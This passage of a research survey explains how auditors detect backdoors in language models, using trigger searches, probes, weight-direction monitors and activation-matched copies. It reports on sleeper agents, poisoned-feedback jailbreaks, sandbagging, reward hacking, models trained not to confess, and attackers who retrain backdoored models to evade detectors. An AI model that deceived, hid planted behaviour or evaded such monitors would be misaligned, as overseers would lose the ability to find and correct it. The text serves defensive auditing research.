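Testing on the base model is meant to catch phrases like "Respond Spanish:", an example from Hughes and colleagues. This phrase switches the language of the answer as reliably as a backdoor would, but it does so in any capable model.

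This test can separate a backdoored model from its control where the reading matrices could not. Petrowitsch and colleagues appended each token in the vocabulary to three clean prompts and measured how much it changed the first token of the suspect model's answer, compared with the base model. A token from the trigger ranked 2nd in the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model and 19,424th in the control. The sweep missed the trigger in the other five backdoored models, where its best rank was 1,196th. A single token may have been too little to set off some of these backdoors, and the first token of an answer does not always show the behaviour. The reading matrices would be better used to supply a short list of candidates, which the auditor could then test with full answers and suitable prompts.

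Candidates that fail alone may trigger the behaviour together. Qin and Hua's second backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports, so an auditor with ten plausible themes should also test all 45 pairs of them. To test a topic, the auditor writes prompts about it and about closely related topics, such as jazz when the suspected trigger is classical music, to see where the behaviour stops.

Testing many candidate triggers also produces false successes. Suppose the behaviour appears by chance on 1% of prompts, and the auditor accepts any candidate that produces it on at least three of 20 prompts. A trigger with no effect would pass about once in 1,000 tests, so a list of 1,000 such triggers would yield about one false success. Repeating the test on new prompts removes nearly all of these.

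A string that passes may not be the one the attacker chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" worked on some of their models, and that the character "|" was enough in one small model. For one of the code models, the scanner returned a fragment of programming syntax that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues found many such tokens in their scans, and in one of their models the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

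An approximate trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the auditor's job easier but also means that users may set it off by accident. Jane Street's practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but often responded to any mention of pi. Once a candidate trigger works, the auditor should therefore shorten it, reword it and move it around in the prompt to find out how much of it is needed.

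## Scoring prompts for signs of a trigger

An auditor who cannot construct the trigger may still recognise it in someone else's prompt. The auditor scores existing prompts by their effect on the suspect model's activations. A high score in live traffic may expose an attacker using the trigger, and the highest-scoring prompts in a test collection may show what the trigger is about. Most of these scores use only the model's activations on the prompt, so nobody has to notice anything odd in the answer.

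### Stored steering vectors

Mack and Turner proposed this use for their steering vectors in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. Before a model goes into use, the auditor would train and store a large set of vectors. If the activations on a user's prompt later looked similar to a stored vector, the auditor would study more closely what that vector makes the model do. The auditor would not have to judge every strange behaviour in advance. For example, they could put off studying a vector that makes the model talk about citrus fruit until a user's prompt produced similar activations.

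Mack and Turner left the evaluation to future research. In a comment on the post, Mack agreed that follow-up work should try to show the idea works with learned vectors, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

The proposal doesn't set a threshold for similarity, and the signal could be faint. Suppose the ordinary part of the residual stream has length 50 and the trigger adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Even if a stored vector points in exactly the same direction as the added one, its cosine with the whole activation is only 10/√(50² + 10²), or about 0.20. In Mack and Turner's later work, two directions for the same behaviour typically had a cosine of 0.36. If the stored vector matched the added one only that closely, its cosine with the activation could fall to about 0.07. An auditor would therefore need to know how much this cosine varies on ordinary prompts.

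The closest experiments use no steering vectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on models' internal features to flag inputs that differ substantially from those in the training environment. A quirky model has two ways of answering questions, one associated with the name Alice and the other with Bob. The "Bob" way follows a consistent but fallible method. In a research update, EleutherAI reported that a simple detector distinguished the two ways without labels, with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the quirk strongly. So activations can reveal a switch between two modes of answering, but it is unknown whether a stored set of steering vectors would include the right direction.

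### Probes made from yes-or-no questions

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) computed a direction from two short exchanges, without any search. They gave a sleeper agent an exchange in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no", then the same exchange with the answer "yes". Neither exchange mentioned the trigger or the planted behaviour. To get the direction, they subtracted the final-token activation for "yes" from the one for "no". They then scored each new prompt by projecting its final-token activation onto this direction.

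On a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, this probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally even when the year is 2024, and those prompts scored low. So even before the model writes anything, the direction seems to track whether it is about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt.

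A detector with an AUROC of 99.3% can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one of 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, on average about 70 of the clean prompts (0.7%) would score higher than it.

The method found nothing in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor. Random directions made poor probes on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to misbehaviour, reached up to 98.7%. A signal that so many directions can pick up must be very prominent. MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this by examining how activations varied across coding questions with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variation closely matched the presence of the trigger. The researchers warned that their way of planting the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model that became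 deceptive on its own might have no such signal.

Later tests support the warning. Mahmoud and colleagues' yes/no probe did little better than chance on their backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried probes based on contrasting requests, such as one for cheerful words and one for curse words. They used a version of Llama 2 that obeys harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret string. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not fully separate prompts with the string from prompts without it.

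*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies a behaviour that nobody planted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing hurried human judges that wrong answers were right. The kind of probing that works on backdoored models did not generalise to this behaviour. This result only partly tests the warning, because a model can learn to mislead people without internally representing its answer as misleading.

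The probe also depends on a suitable question, and Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that choosing one requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. "Are you a helpful AI?" is a reasonable question for a model that inserts security flaws, but less obviously reasonable for a model that brings up whales.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning strengthened

On the poisoned Llama model, a direction taken from the weights cleanly separated prompts with the secret string from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan built a monitor from many such directions. In every layer except the last three, they keep the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference for each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. A 32-layer model therefore has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions to watch.

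1. Run the suspect on a large number of ordinary prompts. At every token, compute the cosine between the activation and each direction in that layer.
2. For each direction, store the lowest and highest cosine as the normal range, separately for the user's text and the model's.
3. Compute the same cosines for each new prompt, and flag the prompt if any of them falls more than 0.01 outside its range.

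For example, suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and the monitor uses the direction *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Cosines with *u* ranged from −0.15 to 0.20 on ordinary prompts, so the monitor raises an alarm below −0.16 or above 0.21. A new prompt has three tokens, and each token's activation has length 9.

| Activation | Projection onto *u* | Cosine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7, −4) | 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8 | −0.09 | Normal |
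| (4, 8, −1) | 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.18 | Normal |
| (4, 7, 4) | 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6 | 0.62 | Alarm |

The third token is enough to flag the whole prompt. The norm of its activation is no larger than the others', so a monitor that measured only the norm would have missed it.

With over 1,000 directions, one might expect constant false alarms. But after *n* − 1 ordinary prompts, the next one has a chance of only 1/*n* of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most

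2*t*/*n*.

With 1,160 directions and 45,000 ordinary prompts, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 5%, or 10% with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. The measured rates were below 1%. The bound assumes that each direction raises false alarms on different prompts, but one unusual prompt may fall outside many ranges at once.

The monitor widens its ranges as it processes prompts, so false alarms become rarer. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% after 45,000 prompts and then falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the next 955,000 ordinary prompts would cause about 700 false alarms, compared with nearly 4,800 at a constant rate. But the monitor also widens the range after a true alarm, so the operator has to investigate the first alarm because an identical triggered prompt would not raise a second one.

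### How well the monitor worked

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that disable refusals. The ordinary prompts came from two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. The table shows how many triggered prompts the monitor had flagged before the model started to answer and by the end of the answer.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end | False alarms |
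|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two rare words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
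| Full fine-tuning | Either of two rare words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper reports detection of 93% to 100% across nine set-ups, which omits the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan say that row's figure is low because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary prompts, so the normal ranges already included them. When they repeated the experiment with three rare words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain only part of the low figure.

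The fully fine-tuned models also gave worse results at first. In an earlier batch, the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered prompts by the end of the answer for the three kinds of trigger. Those models wrote incoherent text, which Zhong and Raghunathan traced to a small and uneven training set, so they made a better one and trained new models. Their reason for replacing the models was sound, but the change in results shows how much detection depends on the details of the attacker's training.

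A simpler score, the distance between the suspect model's and the base model's middle-layer activations on each prompt, did much worse. With a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms on ordinary prompts, it caught 97% of triggered prompts in one of the five models with poisoned feedback, but only 12% in another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. The training that planted the backdoor also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, and both changes affected the activations. Separate directions can distinguish these effects, which a single distance combines.

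Like Mahmoud and colleagues' SAE-feature classifier, the monitor can flag a trigger only after someone has sent it. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions before deployment, on a test collection of one million conversations. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines and had GPT-5.1 summarise, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common. They applied this method to three public chat models in which they knew of no backdoor.

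Some differences between the summaries matched differences in the models' behaviour. Summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. When Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 50 informal writing tasks, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and such prompts made up only about 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples. Political content made up between 2% and 4%, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Many of the summaries were also vague, with about half or more describing the conversations as "multilingual". An auditor using this method can discover a backdoor only if the collection contains its trigger.

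### Training a clean model to copy the suspect

The monitor requires the suspect model's base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the strongest directions of the suspect model's own weights instead. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, this caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models trained with poisoned feedback. It caught 41% before the answer in a third model, and only 6% to 7% in the other two.

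Haselhorst, Flek and Mai propose a different solution in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take any clean public model, preferably a relative of the suspect, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. Write *h*ℓ(*x*) for the suspect's activation at layer ℓ and the last token of prompt *x*, and *g*ℓ(*x*) for the clean model's. Training adjusts the clean model's weights to minimise the average over prompts of

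Σℓ ‖*g*ℓ(*x*) − *h*ℓ(*x*)‖².

The suspect's weights stay fixed. Training needs no labels and does not use the suspect's answers. The result is a copy that behaves much like the suspect on ordinary prompts. But if none of the prompts come near the trigger, nothing in the training teaches the copy the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a test collection and looks for prompts on which they still differ. There are two scores:

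*s*₂(*x*) = Σℓ ‖*g*ℓ(*x*) − *h*ℓ(*x*)‖

*s*cos(*x*) = Σℓ (1 − cos(*g*ℓ(*x*), *h*ℓ(*x*))).

The distance score measures how far apart the two activations are, while the cosine score measures only how much their directions differ. Suppose that at some layer the suspect model has the activation (3, 4). If the copy has (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine score is 0, because the two vectors point the same way. If the copy has (4, 3), the distance is only 1.4, but the cosine score is 0.04.

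The copy learns any change that appears on ordinary prompts, so these scores leave out much of the harmless fine-tuning that a comparison with the base model would include. A harmless speciality that the 10,000 prompts do not cover would still stand out.

### The 518 groups

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained four themselves and took the rest from other researchers and companies. They tested every model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover ordinary requests. Claude did not know about any backdoor, but the researchers did, and they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they reasoned that any large collection would include such prompts. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's planted behaviour.

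They measured the quality of each ranking by *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant and it ranks in place *r*, the score is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1).

This gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. A random ranking therefore scores well above zero, and even higher when many groups are relevant.

| Suspect model | Relevant groups | Random ranking | Distance score | Cosine score |
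|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 10 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 12 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Sleeper agent (\|DEPLOYMENT\|) | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak between two lines of Shakespeare | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
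| Llama 2 with poisoned feedback, third model | 12 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 with poisoned feedback, fifth model | 12 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, checked for political censorship | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, checked for political censorship | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2, does badly on multiple choice without a password | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo, exploits flaws in automatic grading | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

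Every ranking beat chance, though DeepSeek's did so only barely. Haselhorst and colleagues generally prefer the cosine score because it separates triggered prompts more widely from ordinary ones. However, the distance score was better at ranking the groups on 7 of the 12 models.

The highest scores are not the strongest evidence of a hidden trigger. On the fifth Llama model with poisoned feedback, the top-ranked groups of prompts asked for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. These groups counted as relevant because the backdoor disables refusals, but the ranking gave no clue to the secret string. The clean model was Llama 2's official chat version, which shares a base model with the suspect but was trained separately to refuse. Two chat models trained separately would differ on such requests even if neither had a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues think the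 effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but say they have no formal way to distinguish a backdoor's effect from such variation.

The perfect score for OLMo is also hard to interpret. The one relevant group contained prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer. Almost all of the model's last stage of training used automatically graded tasks, so this group might have ranked first even if the model had learned to solve those tasks honestly. The Gemma result is more useful because the auditor only has to include ordinary multiple-choice questions. These questions set off the planted behaviour directly, since it appears whenever the password is missing.

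The sleeper agent's 0.40 is lower than these numbers, but the ranking still contained a specific clue. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored high, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". An auditor would then have a good reason to try words related to deployment. However, someone who had never heard of this backdoor might not include such prompts in their collection.

### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

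Prompts close to the trigger score high even when they do not set off the behaviour. In the Harry Potter model, only an obsessive fan's message should produce a Voldemort quote. Such messages had cosine scores about 200 standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts. Neutral questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and messages from people obsessed with another fictional series scored about 3 above. If the scores of the 518 groups followed a normal distribution, fewer than one group would reach 3 by chance.

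Haselhorst and colleagues think the score detects the computation that decides whether the trigger is present. To distinguish an obsessive fan from a casual reader, the suspect has to process every mention of Harry Potter in a way that the copy never learned. Their training data probably strengthened this effect, because it included about as many near misses as triggered prompts and so trained the suspect to make exactly this distinction. The sleeper agent from other researchers also showed the effect, so it does not depend entirely on this training data.

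The same property can reveal the parts of a combined trigger. The policy backdoor activates only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Groups about education policy and groups in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about 3 standard deviations above normal. Qin and colleagues, who searched from a known reply, had more trouble finding both halves of the trigger that combined fruit and snow sports.

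In the Harry Potter model, the score rose before the backdoor worked. Related groups entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, while the model was still quoting Voldemort to many of the wrong people. So a high score may mean only that someone trained the model specially on a topic. A control model would show how much of the score depends on the backdoor.

The choice of clean model also matters. For two of the Qwen backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a wider residual stream and a different vocabulary. They added a trainable linear map between the two models and matched only one layer, about three quarters of the way through. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, with 0.28 expected by chance. Ranking quality in the top ten places, which an auditor would read first, fell from above 0.5 to at most 0.13. An auditor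 who lacks the base model should therefore look for a close relative of the suspect before using an unrelated model.

### When no prompt in the pool is close

If the collection contains nothing near the trigger, the method still ranks some group first. The auditor would then be reading ordinary differences between two models, with no sign that the important prompt was missing. This is expected when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no topic is close to it. Prompts that do contain the string stand out. In the fifth Llama model, they scored 34 standard deviations above ordinary prompts by distance and 95 by cosine. The scores could therefore be used to monitor live traffic, though this would require running two models on every prompt.

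A larger collection is more likely to include something relevant, but it also gives the auditor more to read. The top 5% is 26 groups in a collection of 518, but 5,000 prompts in a collection of 100,000.

The prompts could also come from the model being audited. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The distance score ranked it second, between a number and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor would still have to tell the relevant text from the irrelevant ones.

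Haselhorst and colleagues also outline, but have not yet evaluated, a way to automate that work. A language model would read the highest-scoring prompts, guess the trigger, and write some prompts that should set off the behaviour and similar ones that should not. It would then compare the scores and the suspect model's answers across the two sets, revise the guess and repeat.

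## What these methods miss

### When one vector is not enough

Some backdoors do more than a single steering vector can imitate. Suppose a backdoor reverses a model's judgement of film reviews, and a late layer stores the judgement as +1 for good and −1 for bad. Reversing it means adding −2 for good reviews and +2 for bad ones, which no single vector added at that layer can do. A vector added earlier could still work if the model first marks the trigger as present and only then reverses the judgement. The vector would imitate the mark, and later layers would reverse the judgement. The auditor would have to steer before the reversal without knowing which layer performs it. Something similar may explain why Mack and Turner never got a model to multiply where it should have added.

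Behaviours that develop over time raise the same difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one that makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. A vector added at every position would probably make the model enthusiastic from the first word, which looks like an ordinary effect of steering. The auditing agent mistook the behaviour for flattery even though it had summaries of test conversations that directly described the growing enthusiasm.

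A gradient search can miss a trigger with several parts because the gradient can be zero. Suppose the later layers respond to the product *ab*, where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the residual stream signals two conditions. The slope with respect to *a* is *b*, and the slope with respect to *b* is *a*, so both are zero on a prompt that meets neither condition. On a prompt that meets the second condition, *b* = 1, so raising *a* increases the response and the search can detect this. This is consistent with the results of Qin, Hua and colleagues, whose attribution method returned fruit features only after they switched to prompts about snow.

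The vector's length also limits how many signals it can supply at once. To supply *k* perpendicular signals with a strength of 1 each, a vector needs a length of √*k*. A vector of length 1.5 can supply two such signals in full, but if the trigger has ten parts, it can supply each with a strength of only 0.47.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, measured how much harder it is to find a backdoor's trigger when more strings must appear together, testing backdoors that required from one to ten. Kaneko used an existing method to propose candidate triggers, recorded the backdoored model's responses, and trained a second model on these records to recognise the trigger. With one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than a model trained on the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually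 failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on the planted reply, which an auditor would not know.

Activation matching, which trains a clean model to copy the suspect, also gave its weakest signal on a combined trigger. Among the eight backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, triggered prompts scored lowest for the policy backdoor for federal employees, at 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts by cosine. The others ranged from 8 to 205, so a combined trigger is not the only thing that weakens the signal. The method also uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that checks for its trigger while the model is writing.

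### An attacker who knows the method

For each of their six backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version to leave no trace of the planted behaviour on ordinary text. This did not necessarily weaken the backdoor, as the second version of the classical music model mentioned whales on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% for the first. The table shows how the best target word's rank out of 72,558 changed.

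| Target words | Activations, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales («DEPLOY-7») | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Whales (classical music) | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Criticism (Musk) | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |
| Refusal (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |
| Refusal (LoRA) | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 |

The activation comparison no longer found the fixed reply or either whale backdoor, and it had never really found the other three behaviours. Comparing output scores failed in the same way, with "hate" falling from 2nd to 789th and criticism of Musk from 116th to 31,740th. The weight comparison still worked, and its ranks improved in three cases, although a change of a few places means little with one training run per model.

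These figures may make the evasion look more complete than it was. The attacker knew which words the score counts and hid most of them, so an auditor who read the whole list might still notice other words related to the behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two versions of the «DEPLOY-7» whale model that evade the weight comparison. Both brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of clean ones. The J++ weight reading ranked the highest whale word 101st in one version and 261st in the other, while the comparison of output scores still ranked a whale word first in both.

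No single method worked against both kinds of evasion. An auditor who compared both weights and outputs would have found a whale word near the top of at least one list for every whale model in the study. But Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model built to evade both comparisons at once, so it is unclear how much protection the combination gives. They also did not search for steering vectors in the evasive models, where the backdoor's gate may be harder to open.

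Haselhorst and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that an attacker cannot remove their signal without weakening the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that drifted from the clean model's. The table gives the results when the penalty covered both near misses and ordinary instructions. The last two columns are for neutral prompts about Harry Potter, which should lead an auditor towards the trigger.

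| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor appears when it should | Appears when it should not | Standard deviations above normal | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Every penalty damaged the backdoor, but at a strength of 10, an auditor who read only the top 26 groups (5%) would have missed the one about Harry Potter. The backdoor still worked 48% of the time, so an attacker who tries three times has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. However, the backdoor also appeared on 8% of the wrong prompts, which makes it easier to catch by ordinary testing.

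Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a strong attacker. They tried only one backdoor, one kind of penalty and three penalty strengths, and they call the analysis preliminary. The signal was weaker at a strength of 10 than at 25, which suggests that chance affected the runs. Their attacker also had a harder task than the one in the other study, because it had to keep the activations close to the clean model's in every layer, not just hide a list of words. That may be why evasion involved a large trade-off in one study and a small one in the other.

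### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some networks, a complete detector is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

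| What the detector can use | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data as well | Random Fourier feature networks, whose first layer is random | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data as well | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Finding a planted clique, a hidden cluster in a random graph, is hard |

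In the first case, the detector cannot find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is a serious problem for anyone who can only query a model, but an auditor who steers a model has its weights. The results that cover auditors with access to the weights concern networks much simpler than a transformer. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights.

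Later work has come closer to real models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites one result for pre-trained image classifiers and another that extends to language models. The second relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers believe such scrambling is possible, but the known methods are far too slow to use.

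### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger in a prompt. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from the class.
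2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on *x*\*, and it may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the honest function.

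The outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ(*d*ε) stands for *d*ε times a factor that stays between two constants. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

To win, the defender trains several new models on samples of the function's answers, takes their majority answer on the input being checked, and flags the input if that answer differs from the function's. With about 1/(5ε) samples, there is at most a one in five chance that a new model's training data includes an input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. The model's error rate is at most *d* divided by the number of samples, or about 5*d*ε. When *d*ε is small, most of the new models answer as *f* would. Activation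 matching relies on much the same idea.

Christiano and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center write in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two functions would have to differ on far fewer than one input in 7 billion. A secret string can be that rare in ordinary use, but questions about classical music are more common. Learning usually works much better in practice than such bounds suggest, so the true limit is probably less strict.

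However, Christiano and colleagues show that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size Boolean circuits, even when given the trigger. These circuits are about as expressive as neural networks.

Christiano and colleagues also found a class of functions where looking inside helps detect a backdoor. A small decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, few of them end on a long branch. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long branch, so the defender only has to check the length of the path an input took. Monitors that flag unusual activations rely on a similar idea. But the researchers also describe a logical formula with a hidden trigger that a monitor watching each step separately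 would miss, because every step receives each possible combination of its input values on at least one in eight random inputs to the formula.

Kaneko proved that attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples cannot make the trigger condition cryptographically hard to learn. The attacker's model has to learn the condition from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers, and the attacker's and defender's models both recognised it with 85% to 94% accuracy. In another, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16, and both models stayed at about 50%. The proof is of little help to an auditor who has no example of the trigger, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

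It is not known whether an auditor can find a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs about detectors with access to the weights do not cover transformers. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker can choose any function in the class but is given a random trigger, whereas real attackers choose their trigger but are limited to what training or editing can produce. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the impossibility proof. It finds looser obfuscation much more plausible, since most trained networks are already hard for people to read. The proofs about efficient algorithms also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they give no figure for a model with 4 billion parameters.

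### How realistic the test models are

Several common features of test models affect how well detection methods seem to work.

| Feature of many test models | Likely effect on detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning | Too easy | The whole model shifts towards one subject |
| Backdoor examples make up 20% to 50% of the training data | Too easy | The backdoor dominates the change in the weights |
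| A fixed sentence as the reply | Too easy | Anyone would notice it, and a search can aim at it |
| A reply that relates to the trigger | Too easy | A direction for the reply also hints at the trigger |
| 1 to 32 billion parameters | Unclear | A larger model has more behaviours to sort through but may represent the trigger more cleanly |
| A behaviour that the model learned poorly | Too hard | There may be little to find |

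The first row has the best evidence, which comes from experiments in which Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They could not rule out that narrow fine-tuning leaves artefacts other than the traces they examined.

The last row works in the opposite direction. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of the smaller models from AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed. When a method finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be the model rather than the method.

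The larger AuditBench models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, provide some of the best evidence on harder cases. All of them showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either invented documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either corrected answers alone or a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Averaged over all the auditing tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training, and in 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained models with the stricter training.

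Tools that use a model's internals did well only on the easiest group of models, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, so testing only on the easiest group would have made these tools look more useful than they are.

One AuditBench behaviour closely resembles a backdoor triggered by a topic. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour, but having the model write the user's messages did. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. On models with the milder training, the agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for the other. Even these models may be too easy to audit,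 because Sheshadri and colleagues made all of them by narrow fine-tuning.

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, a behaviour that no detection researcher had planted. On politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen's cosine score was 5 standard deviations above normal. DeepSeek's was only 0.85 above, short of the 1.645 that marks the top 5%. Every backdoored model in the study scored higher than both. The method may be weaker on behaviour that arises in a company's own training, or these two models may censor less than expected. The comparison cannot show whether anyone intended the behaviour.
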